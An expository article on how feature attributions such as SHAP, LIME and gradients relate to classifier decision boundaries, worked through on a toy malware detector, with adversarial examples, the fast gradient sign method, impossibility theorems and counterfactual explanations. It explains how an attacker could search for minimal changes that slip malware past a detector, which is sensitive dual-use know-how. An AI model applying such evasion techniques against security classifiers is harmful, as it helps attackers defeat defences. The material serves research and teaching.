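# Using Explainable AI to Find Decision Boundaries and Weak Points in Classifiers

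## Classifiers, decision boundaries and feature attributions

A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into classes, such as emails into spam and not spam, card payments into fraudulent and legitimate, or programs into malicious and benign. Most classifiers today learn their rule from labelled examples, and the rule is usually too complicated for a person to read. The field of explainable AI tries to make these models' decisions understandable. Its best-known tools, such as SHAP and LIME, explain a single decision by scoring each part of the input for how strongly, and in which direction, it influenced that decision.

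A fraud analyst can use those numbers to check that the model relied on something sensible. A fraudster who gets hold of them might use them to work out what to change. People have long tried to evade classifiers, and by 2004 researchers were describing how spammers padded their messages with innocent words to get past filters. Explanation tools give both sides a new source of information. Its usefulness depends on how the numbers relate to the decision boundary, which is where the classifier's answer changes.

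### Scores, thresholds and boundaries

Most classifiers work in two steps: they compute a score from the input, then compare the score with a threshold. Take a toy malware detector that looks at three measurements of a program, x1, x2 and x3. Measurements like these are the model's features. All three share one scale, and the average program sits at 0 on each of them. The score is

s(x) = x1 + 4·x2 + 5·x3 − 7

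and the detector labels a program malicious if s is above 0. The average program scores −7, which is comfortably benign. A program with the values (6, 0.5, 0) scores 6 + 2 + 0 − 7 = 1, so the detector labels it malicious, though not by much.

The decision boundary is the set of inputs where the label changes, here every point with s(x) = 0. With two features it would be a straight line, and with three it is a flat plane. A neural network's boundary is typically a curved surface in a space with thousands of dimensions. If there are more than two classes, the model usually computes a score for each and picks the highest, so the boundary is where the top two scores tie. The boundary depends on the threshold as well as the weights. If the detector's owner raised the threshold from 0 to 2, the plane would shift and the program at (6, 0.5, 0) would be labeled benign, even though its score stayed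 the same.

### Adversarial examples

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, gave the name "adversarial examples" to images that they had altered so slightly that a person could hardly see the difference, but that a neural network now got wrong. They wrote the search for such an image as a constrained minimisation. Given an input x and a wrong class l, find the change r that

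minimises ‖r‖, subject to f(x + r) = l and x + r being a valid input.

Here f(x) is the class the model assigns to x, and ‖r‖ is the size of the change r. For their images, "valid" meant that every pixel stayed between 0 and 1. An input's boundary distance is the size of the smallest r that changes its class.

This problem is hard to solve exactly for a neural network. Szegedy and colleagues replaced the condition on the class with a penalty for missing it, then searched for the balance between the penalty and the size of the change at which the class just flipped. This method gives an approximation, so a reported boundary distance for a neural network is often an upper bound, and a smaller change than the one the search found may exist.

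The toy detector is simple enough to solve by hand, once there is a measure of size. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) works with three. The L0 measure counts how many features change, L2 is ordinary straight-line distance, and L∞ is the largest change to any one feature. For the program at (6, 0.5, 0):

- Under L2, the shortest route runs at right angles to the plane, and its length is 1 divided by √(1² + 4² + 5²), or about 0.154.
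- Under L∞, the answer is 0.1. Lowering all three features by 0.1 lowers the score by 0.1 × (1 + 4 + 5) = 1, which brings it to exactly 0.
- Under L0, the answer is 1, because a large enough change to any single feature will do.

The same program therefore has three boundary distances, and a distance quoted without its measure means very little.

The requirement that x + r be valid matters a lot for data other than images. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning via a Systematic Literature Review* (Dyrmishi, Djilani et al., 2025) reviews 53 studies of attacks on models that read tables of data, such as loan applications or network traffic logs. It distinguishes several kinds of restriction. Some features, like date of birth, can't change at all. Others have a fixed type or range, so that an age, for example, has to be a whole number between 0 and 120. And some features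 depend on each other: if total debt is the sum of mortgage and card debt, nobody can plausibly change one of the three alone. Restrictions like these increase the distance to the boundary. If the owner of the toy program can't change x3, the L∞ distance doubles from 0.1 to 0.2, because only the features with weights 1 and 4 can still change.

Attacks that ignore the restrictions produce meaningless values. In *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (2026), an attack designed for images was run without constraints on a table with a categorical "State" column, and the altered rows contained values as high as 247,739. A constrained version of the attack produced only values that made sense.

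An adversarial example must leave the correct answer unchanged, but a numerically small change to an input can still alter its meaning enough to change that answer. Dyrmishi and colleagues point out that switching an applicant from "employed" to "unemployed" alters only one feature but makes the applicant a worse risk, so a lender that rejects the application has not made a mistake.

Software adds a further complication because the attacker has to produce a real program, not just a list of three numbers. There is no clear way to turn the measurements back into a working file. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (2019) sets out constraints for such cases on the object itself: which transformations are available, whether the program still does what it did before, whether the result looks plausible, and whether the change survives any preprocessing.

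### What the attacker can see

The US standards agency NIST (2025) sorts attacks by how much the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the system, which here mainly means the model's parameters (1, 4, 5 and −7 in the toy detector). In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the system's internals and can at most send inputs and look at the outputs. Gray-box attacks fall in between, for instance when the attacker knows the type of model but not its parameters. White-box access is a strong assumption, but NIST studies it because it tests a system against the worst case.

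Dyrmishi and colleagues distinguish black-box attacks that use the model's score from those that use only its label. The difference is large in practice. An attacker who sees scores can lower x2 slightly and observe s fall from 1 to 0.9, while one who sees only labels gets "malicious" both times and learns only that the change was too small to cross the boundary.

### The fast gradient sign method

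The simplest attack for someone with white-box access comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. It needs the gradient, which is the list of slopes showing how fast some output of the model changes as each feature increases. The formula is

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y)).

J is the loss, which grows as the model's output gets further from the correct class y, and θ stands for the model's parameters. The symbol ∇ₓ means the gradient with respect to the input x. Taking the sign keeps only the direction of each slope, +1 or −1, so every feature moves by the same amount ε in whichever direction increases the loss.

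On the toy detector, the correct class is "malicious", so the attack raises the loss by lowering the score. All the weights are positive, so it lowers all three features. With ε = 0.1, the program moves to (5.9, 0.4, −0.1), where the score is 5.9 + 1.6 − 0.5 − 7 = 0. The label is now "benign" because the score is no longer above 0. This ε matches the L∞ distance worked out above because the method finds exactly the most damaging change of a given size when the score is linear, as Goodfellow and colleagues show for logistic regression. For a neural network, the method is an approximation, because the slopes at the starting point may not hold further along. Mollard, Becker and Röhrbein (2026), in *Adversarial Evasion Attacks on Computer Vision using SHAP Values*, describe a later variant that splits ε into smaller steps and recomputes the gradient at each one, which makes the attack much stronger.

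Goodfellow and colleagues argue that tiny changes to an input can have large effects because they add up across features. If a linear model has n features and its weights have average size m, then moving every feature by ε in the right direction shifts the score by ε·m·n. The total effect therefore grows with the number of features, even though each feature changes by only ε. In their 2014 experiments, a logistic regression that told handwritten 3s from 7s made errors on 1.6% of ordinary images. With ε = 0.25, on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1, it made errors on 99%.

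Random noise does far less damage than adversarial changes, because its effects on the classifier's output mostly cancel out. One of the small digit-reading networks that Szegedy and colleagues tested in 2013 misclassified every image after adversarial changes averaging 0.058 per pixel. Random noise about five times that size caused errors on only 5% of images. The direction of a change therefore matters much more than its size, and crossing a boundary with a small change requires information about direction.

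### Shapley values and SHAP

A feature attribution gives each feature a number for how much it contributed to one prediction. The most widely discussed version uses Lloyd Shapley's 1953 method from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among the players who earned it. Lundberg and Lee (2017) applied this method to models in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* under the name SHAP, treating the features as the players and the model's score as the payoff.

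The method needs some way to score an input when only part of it is "present". Write v(S) for the average score when the features in the set S keep the values they have in the input, and all other features take values from a baseline. The baseline can be a single reference input or a whole set of them. For the toy detector, let it be a collection of ordinary programs with mean 0 on every feature. Then v of the empty set is −7, the score of the average program, and v of all three features is 1. With N features, the SHAP value of feature i is

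φᵢ = Σ over S of ( |S|! · (N − |S| − 1)! / N! ) · ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ).

Piece by piece:

- The sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out feature i, including the empty set.
- v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) is the change in score when feature i joins the features already in S.
- The fraction with the factorials is a weight, where |S| is the number of features in S. Suppose the features arrive one at a time in random order. The weight is the probability that exactly the members of S arrive before feature i.

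A SHAP value is therefore the average change that a feature makes on arrival, over all possible orders of arrival. With three features the weights come to 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3. Here is the full calculation for x1, which has the value 6 in the program under examination:

| Features already present | Score before x1 arrives | Score after | Change | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | −7 | −1 | 6 | 1/3 |
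| x2 | −5 | 1 | 6 | 1/6 |
| x3 | −7 | −1 | 6 | 1/6 |
| x2 and x3 | −5 | 1 | 6 | 1/3 |

The SHAP value of x1 is 6. The change is the same in every row because the model only adds its features together, so the order makes no difference. Lundberg and Lee give a shortcut for this case, which is to multiply each weight by the feature's value minus its mean. That gives 1 × 6 = 6 for x1, 4 × 0.5 = 2 for x2 and 5 × 0 = 0 for x3. These add up to 8, the difference between this program's score of 1 and the average score of −7.

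Exact SHAP values always add up in this way, a property Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy. They also require that a feature missing from the input gets no credit, and that a feature's attribution does not go down if the model changes so that the feature's contribution rises or stays the same whatever other features are present. Among methods that explain a score as a sum of feature contributions, only the Shapley formula satisfies all three requirements once v is fixed.

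However, the attributions depend on how v is chosen. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) illustrates this with the model f = x1·x2 at the input (1, 1), where changing only the baseline changes the attributions. With a baseline of (0, 0), changing either feature alone leaves the output at 0, so each gets 1/2. With a baseline of (1, 0), x1 already has its final value, so x2 gets all the credit.

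Correlated features can also be handled in two ways. The marginal version of v(S) fills in absent features from the baseline regardless of the values of the present ones, while the conditional version uses values that usually accompany the present ones. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional version, but several of their practical estimates assume that features are independent, in which case the two versions agree.

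When features aren't independent, the gap can be considerable. Suppose that programs with x1 = 6 have an x3 of 0.6 on average, that x3 = 0 gives no information about x1, and that x2 is unrelated to both. The conditional SHAP values are then 7.5, 2 and −1.5 where the marginal ones are 6, 2 and 0. They still sum to 8. But x3 now counts as evidence against "malicious", since it is lower than x1 would lead one to expect. (The values 6, 2 and 0 are the marginal ones.)

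### Why SHAP values are usually estimates

Each feature is either present or absent, so N features form 2^N subsets, and an exact calculation needs v for every one of them. Three features form 8 subsets, while twenty form about a million, and each v(S) may be an average over many baseline inputs. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit at around 20 features. A small colour image of 64 by 64 pixels has 12,288 input values, far too many for exact calculation with a general model.

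Software estimates feature attributions by sampling. The most direct way is to draw a random order of the features, add them one by one, record how much the score changes at each step, and repeat with new orders. The average change for each feature is an unbiased estimate of its attribution. The variance of this estimate is inversely proportional to the number of orders drawn, so halving the typical error takes four times as many orders.

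Lundberg and Lee's own general-purpose method, Kernel SHAP, estimates SHAP values by regression. It switches random subsets of features on and off, records the model's scores, and fits a weighted linear model whose coefficients are the estimates. The coefficients would be exact if it used every subset. Both approaches need only black-box access to a model that returns scores.

Some models allow shortcuts if their internals are accessible. A linear model takes one multiplication per feature, as above. For models built from decision trees, the TreeSHAP algorithm uses the structure of the trees to compute exact values in a reasonable time, though it also requires choosing a version of v.

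### Gradients, Integrated Gradients and LIME

The plain gradient of the score is the simplest attribution. It gives each feature's local sensitivity, meaning how fast the score changes when that feature alone changes slightly. For the toy detector, the sensitivities are 1, 4 and 5 at every input. The gradient uses no baseline, and its neighbourhood is as small as possible because only the slope at the input itself counts. Computing it exactly requires white-box access, but someone who can see scores can estimate it by slightly changing one feature at a time. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, object that gradients go to zero wherever a model's output levels off. In their example, the output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, even though x alone moved the output from its value at x = 0.

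Their alternative, Integrated Gradients, collects the slopes along the whole way from a baseline x′ to the input x. The attribution of feature i is

(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα,

that is, the distance the feature travels, times its average slope along the straight line between the two points. (F is the model's output, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input.) The attributions add up to F(x) − F(x′), much like SHAP values. Sundararajan and colleagues advise picking a baseline with a score near zero, such as a black image for a network that recognises objects. The toy detector's slopes never change, so starting from the average program the method returns 6, 2 and 0 again. It can part ways with SHAP on other models. For a model that outputs the smaller of two features, at the input (1, 3) with a baseline of (0, 0), Integrated Gradients assigns everything to the first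 feature, while the Shapley calculation gives each of them half. The method needs gradients, hence normally white-box access, but it's cheap: between 20 and 300 gradient computations are typically enough.

LIME, from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, works entirely from the outside. It makes many altered copies of the input by switching parts of it off, for example by deleting words from a text or greying out patches of an image. It sends each copy to the model and fits a simple model g to the answers by minimising

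L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g).

L measures how badly g reproduces the outputs of the real model f on the altered copies. The term πₓ makes copies closer to the original count more, and Ω penalises complexity. In practice g is a linear model limited to K features, and its coefficients are the explanation. LIME needs only black-box access, and labels alone can be enough, because Ribeiro and colleagues allow f to be either a probability or a yes-or-no indicator. LIME has no single baseline. The user chooses both what "off" means and how wide the neighbourhood is, and these choices affect the explanation. If "off" means setting a feature of the toy detector to its mean of 0, and g may use all three features without Ω shrinking the coefficients, the fitted coefficients are 6, 2 and 0. If the user instead jitters the raw numbers slightly around (6, 0.5, 0) and fits a linear model to the scores, the coefficients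 are 1, 4 and 5.

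## Importance, sensitivity and distance to the boundary

LIME returns either 6, 2 and 0 or 1, 4 and 5 for the toy detector's three features, depending on how the user sets it up. Both sets of numbers describe the model correctly, but they put the features in opposite orders. That is awkward for anyone who hopes to find a classifier's weak points by reading an attribution, because the hope rests on an argument like this:

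1. An attribution measures how much each feature moved the score.
2. Whatever moved the score can move it back.
3. So the features with the largest attributions are the weak points.

SHAP values measure how much each feature moved the score relative to a baseline, but the phrase "move it back" is ambiguous. It could mean returning a feature all the way to its baseline value or making the smallest change that carries the input across the boundary.

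### Three measurements of the same prediction

Importance, in SHAP's sense, is the attribution φᵢ: feature i's share of the gap between the input's score and the average score on the baseline. Local sensitivity is the slope of the score at the input, ∂s/∂xᵢ. Boundary distance, when only one feature may change, is

dᵢ = the smallest |r| such that changing xᵢ to xᵢ + r changes the class.

*Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) uses this distance in one definition of a counterfactual explanation. The method finds the feature with the smallest dᵢ and reports the input with that feature changed.

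For a linear score with weights wᵢ and baseline averages bᵢ, each quantity has a short formula:

φᵢ = wᵢ(xᵢ − bᵢ),  ∂s/∂xᵢ = wᵢ,  dᵢ = |s(x)| / |wᵢ|.

The program at (6, 0.5, 0) has a score of 1, which gives these values:

| Feature | SHAP value | Local sensitivity | Reduction needed to reach the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| x2 | 2 | 4 | 0.25 |
| x3 | 0 | 5 | 0.2 |

SHAP values rank the features x1, x2, x3, but ranking them by how easily each can reach the boundary reverses the order. x1 has the largest SHAP value because it is 6 units above its average, even though each unit adds only one point. x3 has a SHAP value of 0 because it is exactly at its average, and this would be true whatever its weight. The reversal isn't due to errors in the SHAP values, which are exact for this linear model, or to differences in units, since all three features share one scale.

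Combining the formulas gives dᵢ = |s(x)| · |xᵢ − bᵢ| / |φᵢ| wherever φᵢ isn't zero. So for a linear model, the largest attribution reliably marks the shortest distance only if the features all lie about equally far from their baselines. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues, 2020) gives an example where the largest attribution does mark the shortest distance. The classifier outputs 1 if 0.45·x1 + 0.1·x2 is at least 0.5, and the input is (1, 1). With a baseline of (0, 0), both features are one unit from their baselines, and x1 has both the larger SHAP value and the shorter distance, about 0.11 against 0.5 for x2.

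Even on the toy detector, the SHAP ranking is right for an attacker who can only replace a feature with its average value. Replacing x1 takes the score from 1 to −5, replacing x2 takes it to −1, and replacing x3 leaves it unchanged, which matches the SHAP values of 6, 2 and 0. The ranking is also right to put x1 first if lowering x1 takes a tenth as much effort per unit as lowering the others, because the easiest route to the boundary then goes through x1. But the attribution doesn't show how much effort each change takes or which changes are possible, so the attacker has to get that information elsewhere.

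Roughly the same relationship holds for models that are nearly linear. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (Taimeskhanov and Garreau, 2025) considers methods whose attributions sum to the score minus the baseline's score, are zero for features the model never uses, and add together when models are added together. On a smooth model, any such method returns the gradient times the distance from the baseline, plus an error. With features scaled between 0 and 1, the error is at most L·d·M/2, where d is the number of features, M is the model's largest curvature, and L limits how fast the attributions can change when the model's output changes. A linear model has no error because M = 0, but for a strongly curved model with thousands of features the bound is too loose to be useful.

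Importance and sensitivity also differ on real data. *Impact Range Assessment (IRA)* (2026) introduces a measure of how sensitive a regression model's predictions are to each feature across its range in the data. SHAP largely agreed with permutation importance, which measures how much shuffling a feature's values worsens predictions. The sensitivity measure ranked the features differently from both.

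Which feature is most important also depends on how "importance" is defined. *Reinfier and Reintrainer* (2024), a paper on verifying reinforcement-learning systems, defines a feature as more important if a smaller change to it is enough to alter the output. By that definition, x3 is the toy detector's most important feature.

### An AND rule and an OR rule with the same attributions

The toy detector only adds its features together. When features interact, identical attributions can go with different boundaries.

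Suppose two classifiers check a program for the same two suspicious features. One outputs 1 if both features are present (the AND rule), and the other outputs 1 if at least one is (the OR rule). The program has both features, so the input is (1, 1), and the baseline is (0, 0). The AND rule behaves like the product x1·x2 in Sarpong and Commey's example, so each feature gets a SHAP value of 0.5. Under the OR rule, whichever feature is added first gets all the credit. Each feature comes first in half of the possible orders, so each again gets a SHAP value of 0.5.

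Removing one feature changes the AND rule's output to 0 but leaves the OR rule's output at 1. The L0 distance to the boundary is therefore 1 for the AND rule and 2 for the OR rule, but the attributions are 0.5 and 0.5 for both, so they can't be used to tell the two cases apart. Any other attribution method will give the same values if its attributions add up to the change in output and are equal for interchangeable features.

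The gap widens with more features. With ten, each feature gets an attribution of 0.1 under either rule. Removing any one of them flips the AND rule's decision, but flipping the OR rule's decision requires removing all ten. A long list of small attributions can therefore accompany either a very fragile decision or a very robust one.

Mothilal and colleagues measured how often top-ranked features can change a decision by themselves. They took 200 random test inputs from each of three datasets on incomes and loans, and searched for counterfactual explanations while allowing only one feature to change. They call the share of successful searches the feature's necessity. In the German-Credit dataset, which has 20 features, none of the top three features from LIME or SHAP scored above 50%, and they often scored below 30%. Changing the features outside the top three succeeded almost every time, but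 this comparison is uneven because it allows 17 features to change instead of one. Still, even changing all of the top three together was not enough for every input.

The results differed on their LendingClub data. The lender had already condensed much of what it knew about each borrower into a loan grade, and LIME ranked the grade first for 98% of inputs. Changing LIME's top feature was nearly always enough to find one counterfactual explanation. Across the datasets, higher-ranked features generally had higher necessity than lower-ranked ones, with one exception in LIME's ranking for the income data. So the rankings gave some information about the boundary in these experiments, though changing a top-ranked feature alone often couldn't change the decision. The datasets had only 8 to 20 features each.

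Attributions of zero also need careful interpretation. SHAP gave x3 a value of 0 at one input, but *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) shows that a feature can have a SHAP value of 0 at every input in the data while the model still depends on it. In the paper's example, the data have two features and lie on a ring. The usual, marginal version of SHAP combines coordinates from different data points, and many of those combinations fall off the ring. Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose the model's outputs there so that the first feature's contributions cancel everywhere on the ring, although the outputs on the ring clearly vary with that feature.

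A simple remedy is to shuffle each column of the data table independently before computing SHAP values, so that the explained inputs include the off-ring combinations. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that if a feature's average absolute SHAP value is small on the shuffled data, discarding the feature has little effect on the model's predictions. A defender who discards features based on SHAP values from unshuffled data does not have this guarantee.

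### The impossibility theorems

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau and colleagues (2022) ask how much anyone can infer about a model's behaviour from attributions in general. Their main theorems cover all complete and linear methods, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. Completeness is the adding-up property that Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy. Linearity means that if a model is a sum of simpler models, its attributions are the sums of theirs.

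The class of possible models also has to be moderately rich. Roughly, one must be able to change a model away from the input without changing it near the input. Neural networks easily satisfy this. Some of the baseline also has to lie in the region where the model changes, or the change would not affect the attributions.

A variation on the toy detector illustrates the proof. It replaces the term x1 in the score with a function g(x1) that starts at 0, rises by 1.4 points per unit to 7 at x1 = 5, and then falls by one point per unit. The baseline is the single program (0, 0, 0). Since g(6) = 6, the program at (6, 0.5, 0) still scores 1. Its SHAP values are still 6, 2 and 0, because in an additive model the attribution of x1 is g(6) − g(0), which doesn't depend on the shape of g between those points. Integrated Gradients gives the same numbers. But lowering x1 by one unit now raises the score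 from 1 to 2. The shortest way to the boundary through x1 is now to raise it by one unit, rather than lower it by one unit as in the original detector.

Suppose a rule uses the attributions to predict whether lowering x1 a little would lower the score. The original and altered detectors produce identical attributions, so the rule must output "yes" with the same probability p for both. It is then right about the original with probability p and about the altered version with probability 1 − p. Its true positive rate and true negative rate, each measured on the model in the class where it is lowest, can therefore add up to at most 1, which random guessing also achieves.

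Theorem 3.3 in the paper generalises this argument. Given two competing descriptions of how a model behaves near the input, one can change the rest of each model until the attributions match, and then no rule based on those attributions beats guessing in the worst case. Bilodeau and colleagues apply the result to finding features that a model relies on but shouldn't, and to algorithmic recourse, which means working out what a person should change to get a better decision. Recourse is very close to evasion, because both involve looking for a change to the input that moves it across the boundary.

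The theorem doesn't apply to plain gradients because they aren't complete. The slope in x1 is 1 for the original detector and −1 for the altered one, so the gradient distinguishes them. Bilodeau and colleagues show that gradients work for questions about sufficiently small changes, since a smooth function is approximately linear over a short distance. How small the changes must be depends on the model. In the altered detector, the slope of −1 holds for one unit below the input and then reverses.

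A worst case can be very rare, so the paper also shows that, for a simple family of random models, the sign of the attribution gives the wrong direction at least a quarter of the time. A figure like that can arise in a model with one feature that runs from the baseline to the input in two straight pieces of equal length, each with a random slope that is equally likely to be positive or negative. The two slopes have opposite signs half the time. In half of those cases, the piece further from the input is steeper, so it determines the sign of the attribution, which is then the opposite of the sign of the slope at the input.

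Bilodeau and colleagues then tested attribution methods on neural networks that were not designed to fool them. They retrained ten networks on each of eight datasets and set two tasks, recourse and detecting spurious features. SHAP and Integrated Gradients often did little better than guessing. These 2022 results come from the networks of that time, but they count against the idea that the theorem applies only to contrived models.

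### Querying the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know, then evaluating the model on changed inputs until the answer is clear. Lowering each feature of the toy detector in turn by 0.25 would give scores of 0.75, 0 and −0.25, so three queries are enough to show that x2 and x3 are weak points. An exact SHAP calculation needs v for all eight subsets of the features, and it points to x1.

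Random queries work well if a fair share of the possible changes would alter the class. If that share is q, then n independent random tries all miss with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. For q = 5%, 60 tries all miss less than 5% of the time. But if only one change in a million works, it takes about three million tries to get the same miss rate. Small adversarial changes to images are often this rare, which is why Szegedy and colleagues found random noise much less damaging than changes in a chosen direction. Using an attribution to choose where to query first might still help in such cases. The theorems don't rule this out for the models people train in practice, and measuring the benefit requires an experiment that compares searches with and without attributions.

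### How far the theorems reach

The main theorem concerns the worst model in a class, so someone who knows that the model comes from a narrower class may be able to infer more. Günther and colleagues work out when this happens. In their framework, a person knows the class and the model's prediction at one input, then receives an explanation. They call the explanation informative if it reduces the complexity of the set of possible models, measured by how well the set can fit random labels.

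By this standard, SHAP is uninformative about decision trees of unlimited depth but informative about trees with a known maximum depth, given enough sample points. Gradients are uninformative about differentiable functions in general but informative about those whose slopes have a known bound and can't change too quickly.

In the proof for deep trees, the SHAP values at an input depend only on the model's average output and its outputs at points that share at least one feature value with that input. A deep enough tree can have almost any outputs at other points. This matters for evasion because an attack like the fast gradient sign method typically shifts every feature a little, producing a point that shares no feature value with the original. The model's output at that point affects the SHAP values only through the overall average.

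Gradients also have a weakness, which Günther and colleagues illustrate with linear functions that have tiny, steep wiggles. Adding 0.01·sin(1000·x1) to the toy detector's score changes the score by at most 0.01, so the boundary barely moves. But the slope in x1 then swings between −9 and 11, depending on the exact input, while the SHAP value of x1 changes by at most 0.02. Someone planning a change much larger than the wiggles would do better to ignore the gradient in this case, so its advantage in Bilodeau and colleagues' analysis is confined to very short range. Günther and colleagues suggest that developers publish each explanation with a guarantee that it changes only slowly within a given radius. With this guarantee, gradients are informative about some classes of models for which gradients alone are not.

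Another way to get around the theorem is to move the baseline closer to the input. With (5.9, 0.4, −0.1) as the baseline, the toy program's SHAP values are 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5, which is the right order for finding the boundary. A function like g also has much less room to change direction undetected between the baseline and the input. However, these values no longer show why the program scores so much higher than an ordinary one, which is usually what a malware analyst wants to know, so that purpose needs a different baseline.

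The blog post *Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?* gives a more practical reply to critics of explanation methods in general. It argues that misleading cases don't show that a method does more harm than good overall, and that SHAP behaves as expected on simple models. For a linear model, plotting a feature's SHAP values against the feature's own values across many inputs recovers the slope. This is a good point, and it qualifies the example of x3. The explanation of a single program doesn't show the weight of x3, but the explanations of two programs with different values of x3 do, if the reader knows that the model is linear. The post's defence is weaker when a single explanation is used to find weak points, because the reversed ranking occurs in the kind of simple model where SHAP works best.

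*Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) compares sets of trained models that perform about equally well on the same data, and checks whether their LIME and SHAP explanations are consistent with how the models respond to changed features. The check failed in about 14% of the pairs to which it applied. This suggests that the explanations identify the top features correctly in most cases, but the check concerns the direction of a response and does not measure the distance to the boundary.

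The ranking depends heavily on which model is explained. In *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), retraining a model with a different random seed changed the top SHAP feature in 68% of 77 public datasets. SHAP computes correct values for each retrained model, but when features are correlated, equally good models can rely on different ones. An attacker who explains a home-made copy of the target may therefore get a ranking that doesn't fit the target. However, *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* reports that LIME picked the same top feature for all 27 models on a wine-quality dataset, so the ranking doesn't always change between models.

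Explanations also vary with the choice of method. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

### Attributions designed around the boundary

Fokkema and colleagues (2023) prove that no attribution method can always be both recourse sensitive and robust. An attribution is recourse sensitive if it points towards a change that would alter the decision, and robust if it doesn't change abruptly when the input changes slightly. This result limits attempts to design attributions that are better suited than SHAP values to finding weak points.

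The conflict appears even with one feature. Suppose a lender accepts applicants below −1 or above 1 and rejects everyone in between, and each applicant can move by at most 1.5. An applicant at −0.9 has to move down to be accepted, because 1 is out of reach, and an applicant at 0.9 has to move up. An attribution that varies smoothly between them must be 0 at some point, which means no recommended change for an applicant who could have been accepted. One remedy that Fokkema and colleagues discuss is to return several attributions at once.

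*Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index* (Huang, Létoffé and Marques-Silva, 2025) keeps the Shapley formula but changes the payoff, v(S), to depend on how many adversarial examples become impossible once the features in S are fixed. It counts only adversarial examples in which every change is needed to alter the class. In a companion paper, *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, the same three researchers point to models for which even exact SHAP scores mislead about the relative influence of features.

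The worked example has three features and seven such inputs. One changes features 1 and 2, four change features 1 and 3, and two change features 2 and 3. Fixing feature 3 rules out six of the seven, fixing feature 1 rules out five, and fixing feature 2 rules out three, so feature 3 gets the highest score. Ordinary SHAP ranks the features in the same order here if the baseline consists of all 18 possible inputs. For decision trees the new scores take polynomial time to compute, but for other models the number of feature sets to examine can grow exponentially.

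Even these scores can't distinguish the AND rule from the OR rule. When adversarial examples are counted one by one, the formula gives scores of 0.5 and 0.5 for both rules. The altered inputs do distinguish them, since they are (0, 1) and (1, 0) for AND but only (0, 0) for OR.

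## Counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples

An altered input that changes the decision, like (0, 1) for the AND rule, can serve as an explanation by itself. A bank might tell a rejected applicant, "With 2,000 more income you would have got the loan." This is a counterfactual explanation, which describes a nearby input that would have received a different decision. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed giving such explanations to people affected by automated decisions, so that they could understand a decision, contest it, or get a better one next time. They argued that none of this requires seeing the model's internal logic.

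Someone trying to get malware past a filter also wants to know which nearby input would receive a different decision.

### The same minimisation

To find a counterfactual, Wachter and colleagues look for the input x′ that minimises

λ · (s(x′) − t)² + d(x, x′).

Here s is the model's score, t is the score the applicant wants, and d measures how far x′ is from the original input x. The search raises the weight λ until s(x′) is close enough to t. This can be set beside the problem that Szegedy and colleagues wrote down for adversarial examples:

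| Part of the problem | Adversarial example | Counterfactual explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown | the change r | the new input x′, which is x + r |
| Quantity to keep small | ‖r‖ | d(x, x′) |
| Condition on the output | the model gives the wrong class l | the model gives the desired score t |
| How the search handles the condition | a penalty for missing it | a penalty for missing it |
| Limits on the input | x + r must be valid | none in the formula |

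Counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples come from the same computation, whether the target class is one an attacker considers wrong or one an applicant desires. Wachter and colleagues noticed this and described an adversarial change as "a counterfactual by a different name".

In one of the researchers' tests, a small neural network predicted law students' grades from earlier grades, an entrance exam and race, which the data coded as 0 for white and 1 for Black. Because of the missing limits in the last row, the search returned counterfactual students with invalid race values, such as 0.3 or −0.4. When the researchers restricted race to 0 or 1, the counterfactuals for the Black students in their example changed the students' race to white, which is evidence that the network's predictions depended on race.

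The choice of distance d also affects how many features change. Wachter and colleagues suggest summing the absolute changes to the features, each divided by how much that feature typically varies in the data. This measure, a weighted form of the L1 distance, favours changing only a few features, which makes the explanation easier to follow. Attacks on images more often spread a small change over many pixels.

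### The toy program's nearest counterfactual

The program at (6, 0.5, 0) scores 1, and the weights of the toy detector are (1, 4, 5). Under straight-line distance, the shortest way to a score of 0 runs directly against the weights:

x′ = x − s(x) · w / ‖w‖² = (6, 0.5, 0) − (1, 4, 5)/42 ≈ (5.976, 0.405, −0.119).

Here ‖w‖² is 42, and the length of the change is 1/√42, or about 0.154, which is the L2 boundary distance found earlier. Under L1, if the three features vary equally, the nearest counterfactual is (6, 0.5, −0.2), which changes only x3. Under L∞, it is (5.9, 0.4, −0.1). The fast gradient sign method reached the same point, so the attack had already computed a counterfactual.

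All three points are on the decision boundary, whereas the SHAP values 6, 2 and 0 don't identify any input where the label changes. A counterfactual is also easy to check, because one query shows whether the model gives the other label.

The altered detector from the impossibility argument has the same SHAP values, but its nearest counterfactual is about (6.024, 0.405, −0.119). The two counterfactuals move x1 in opposite directions, so they reveal a difference between the detectors that the SHAP values don't show.

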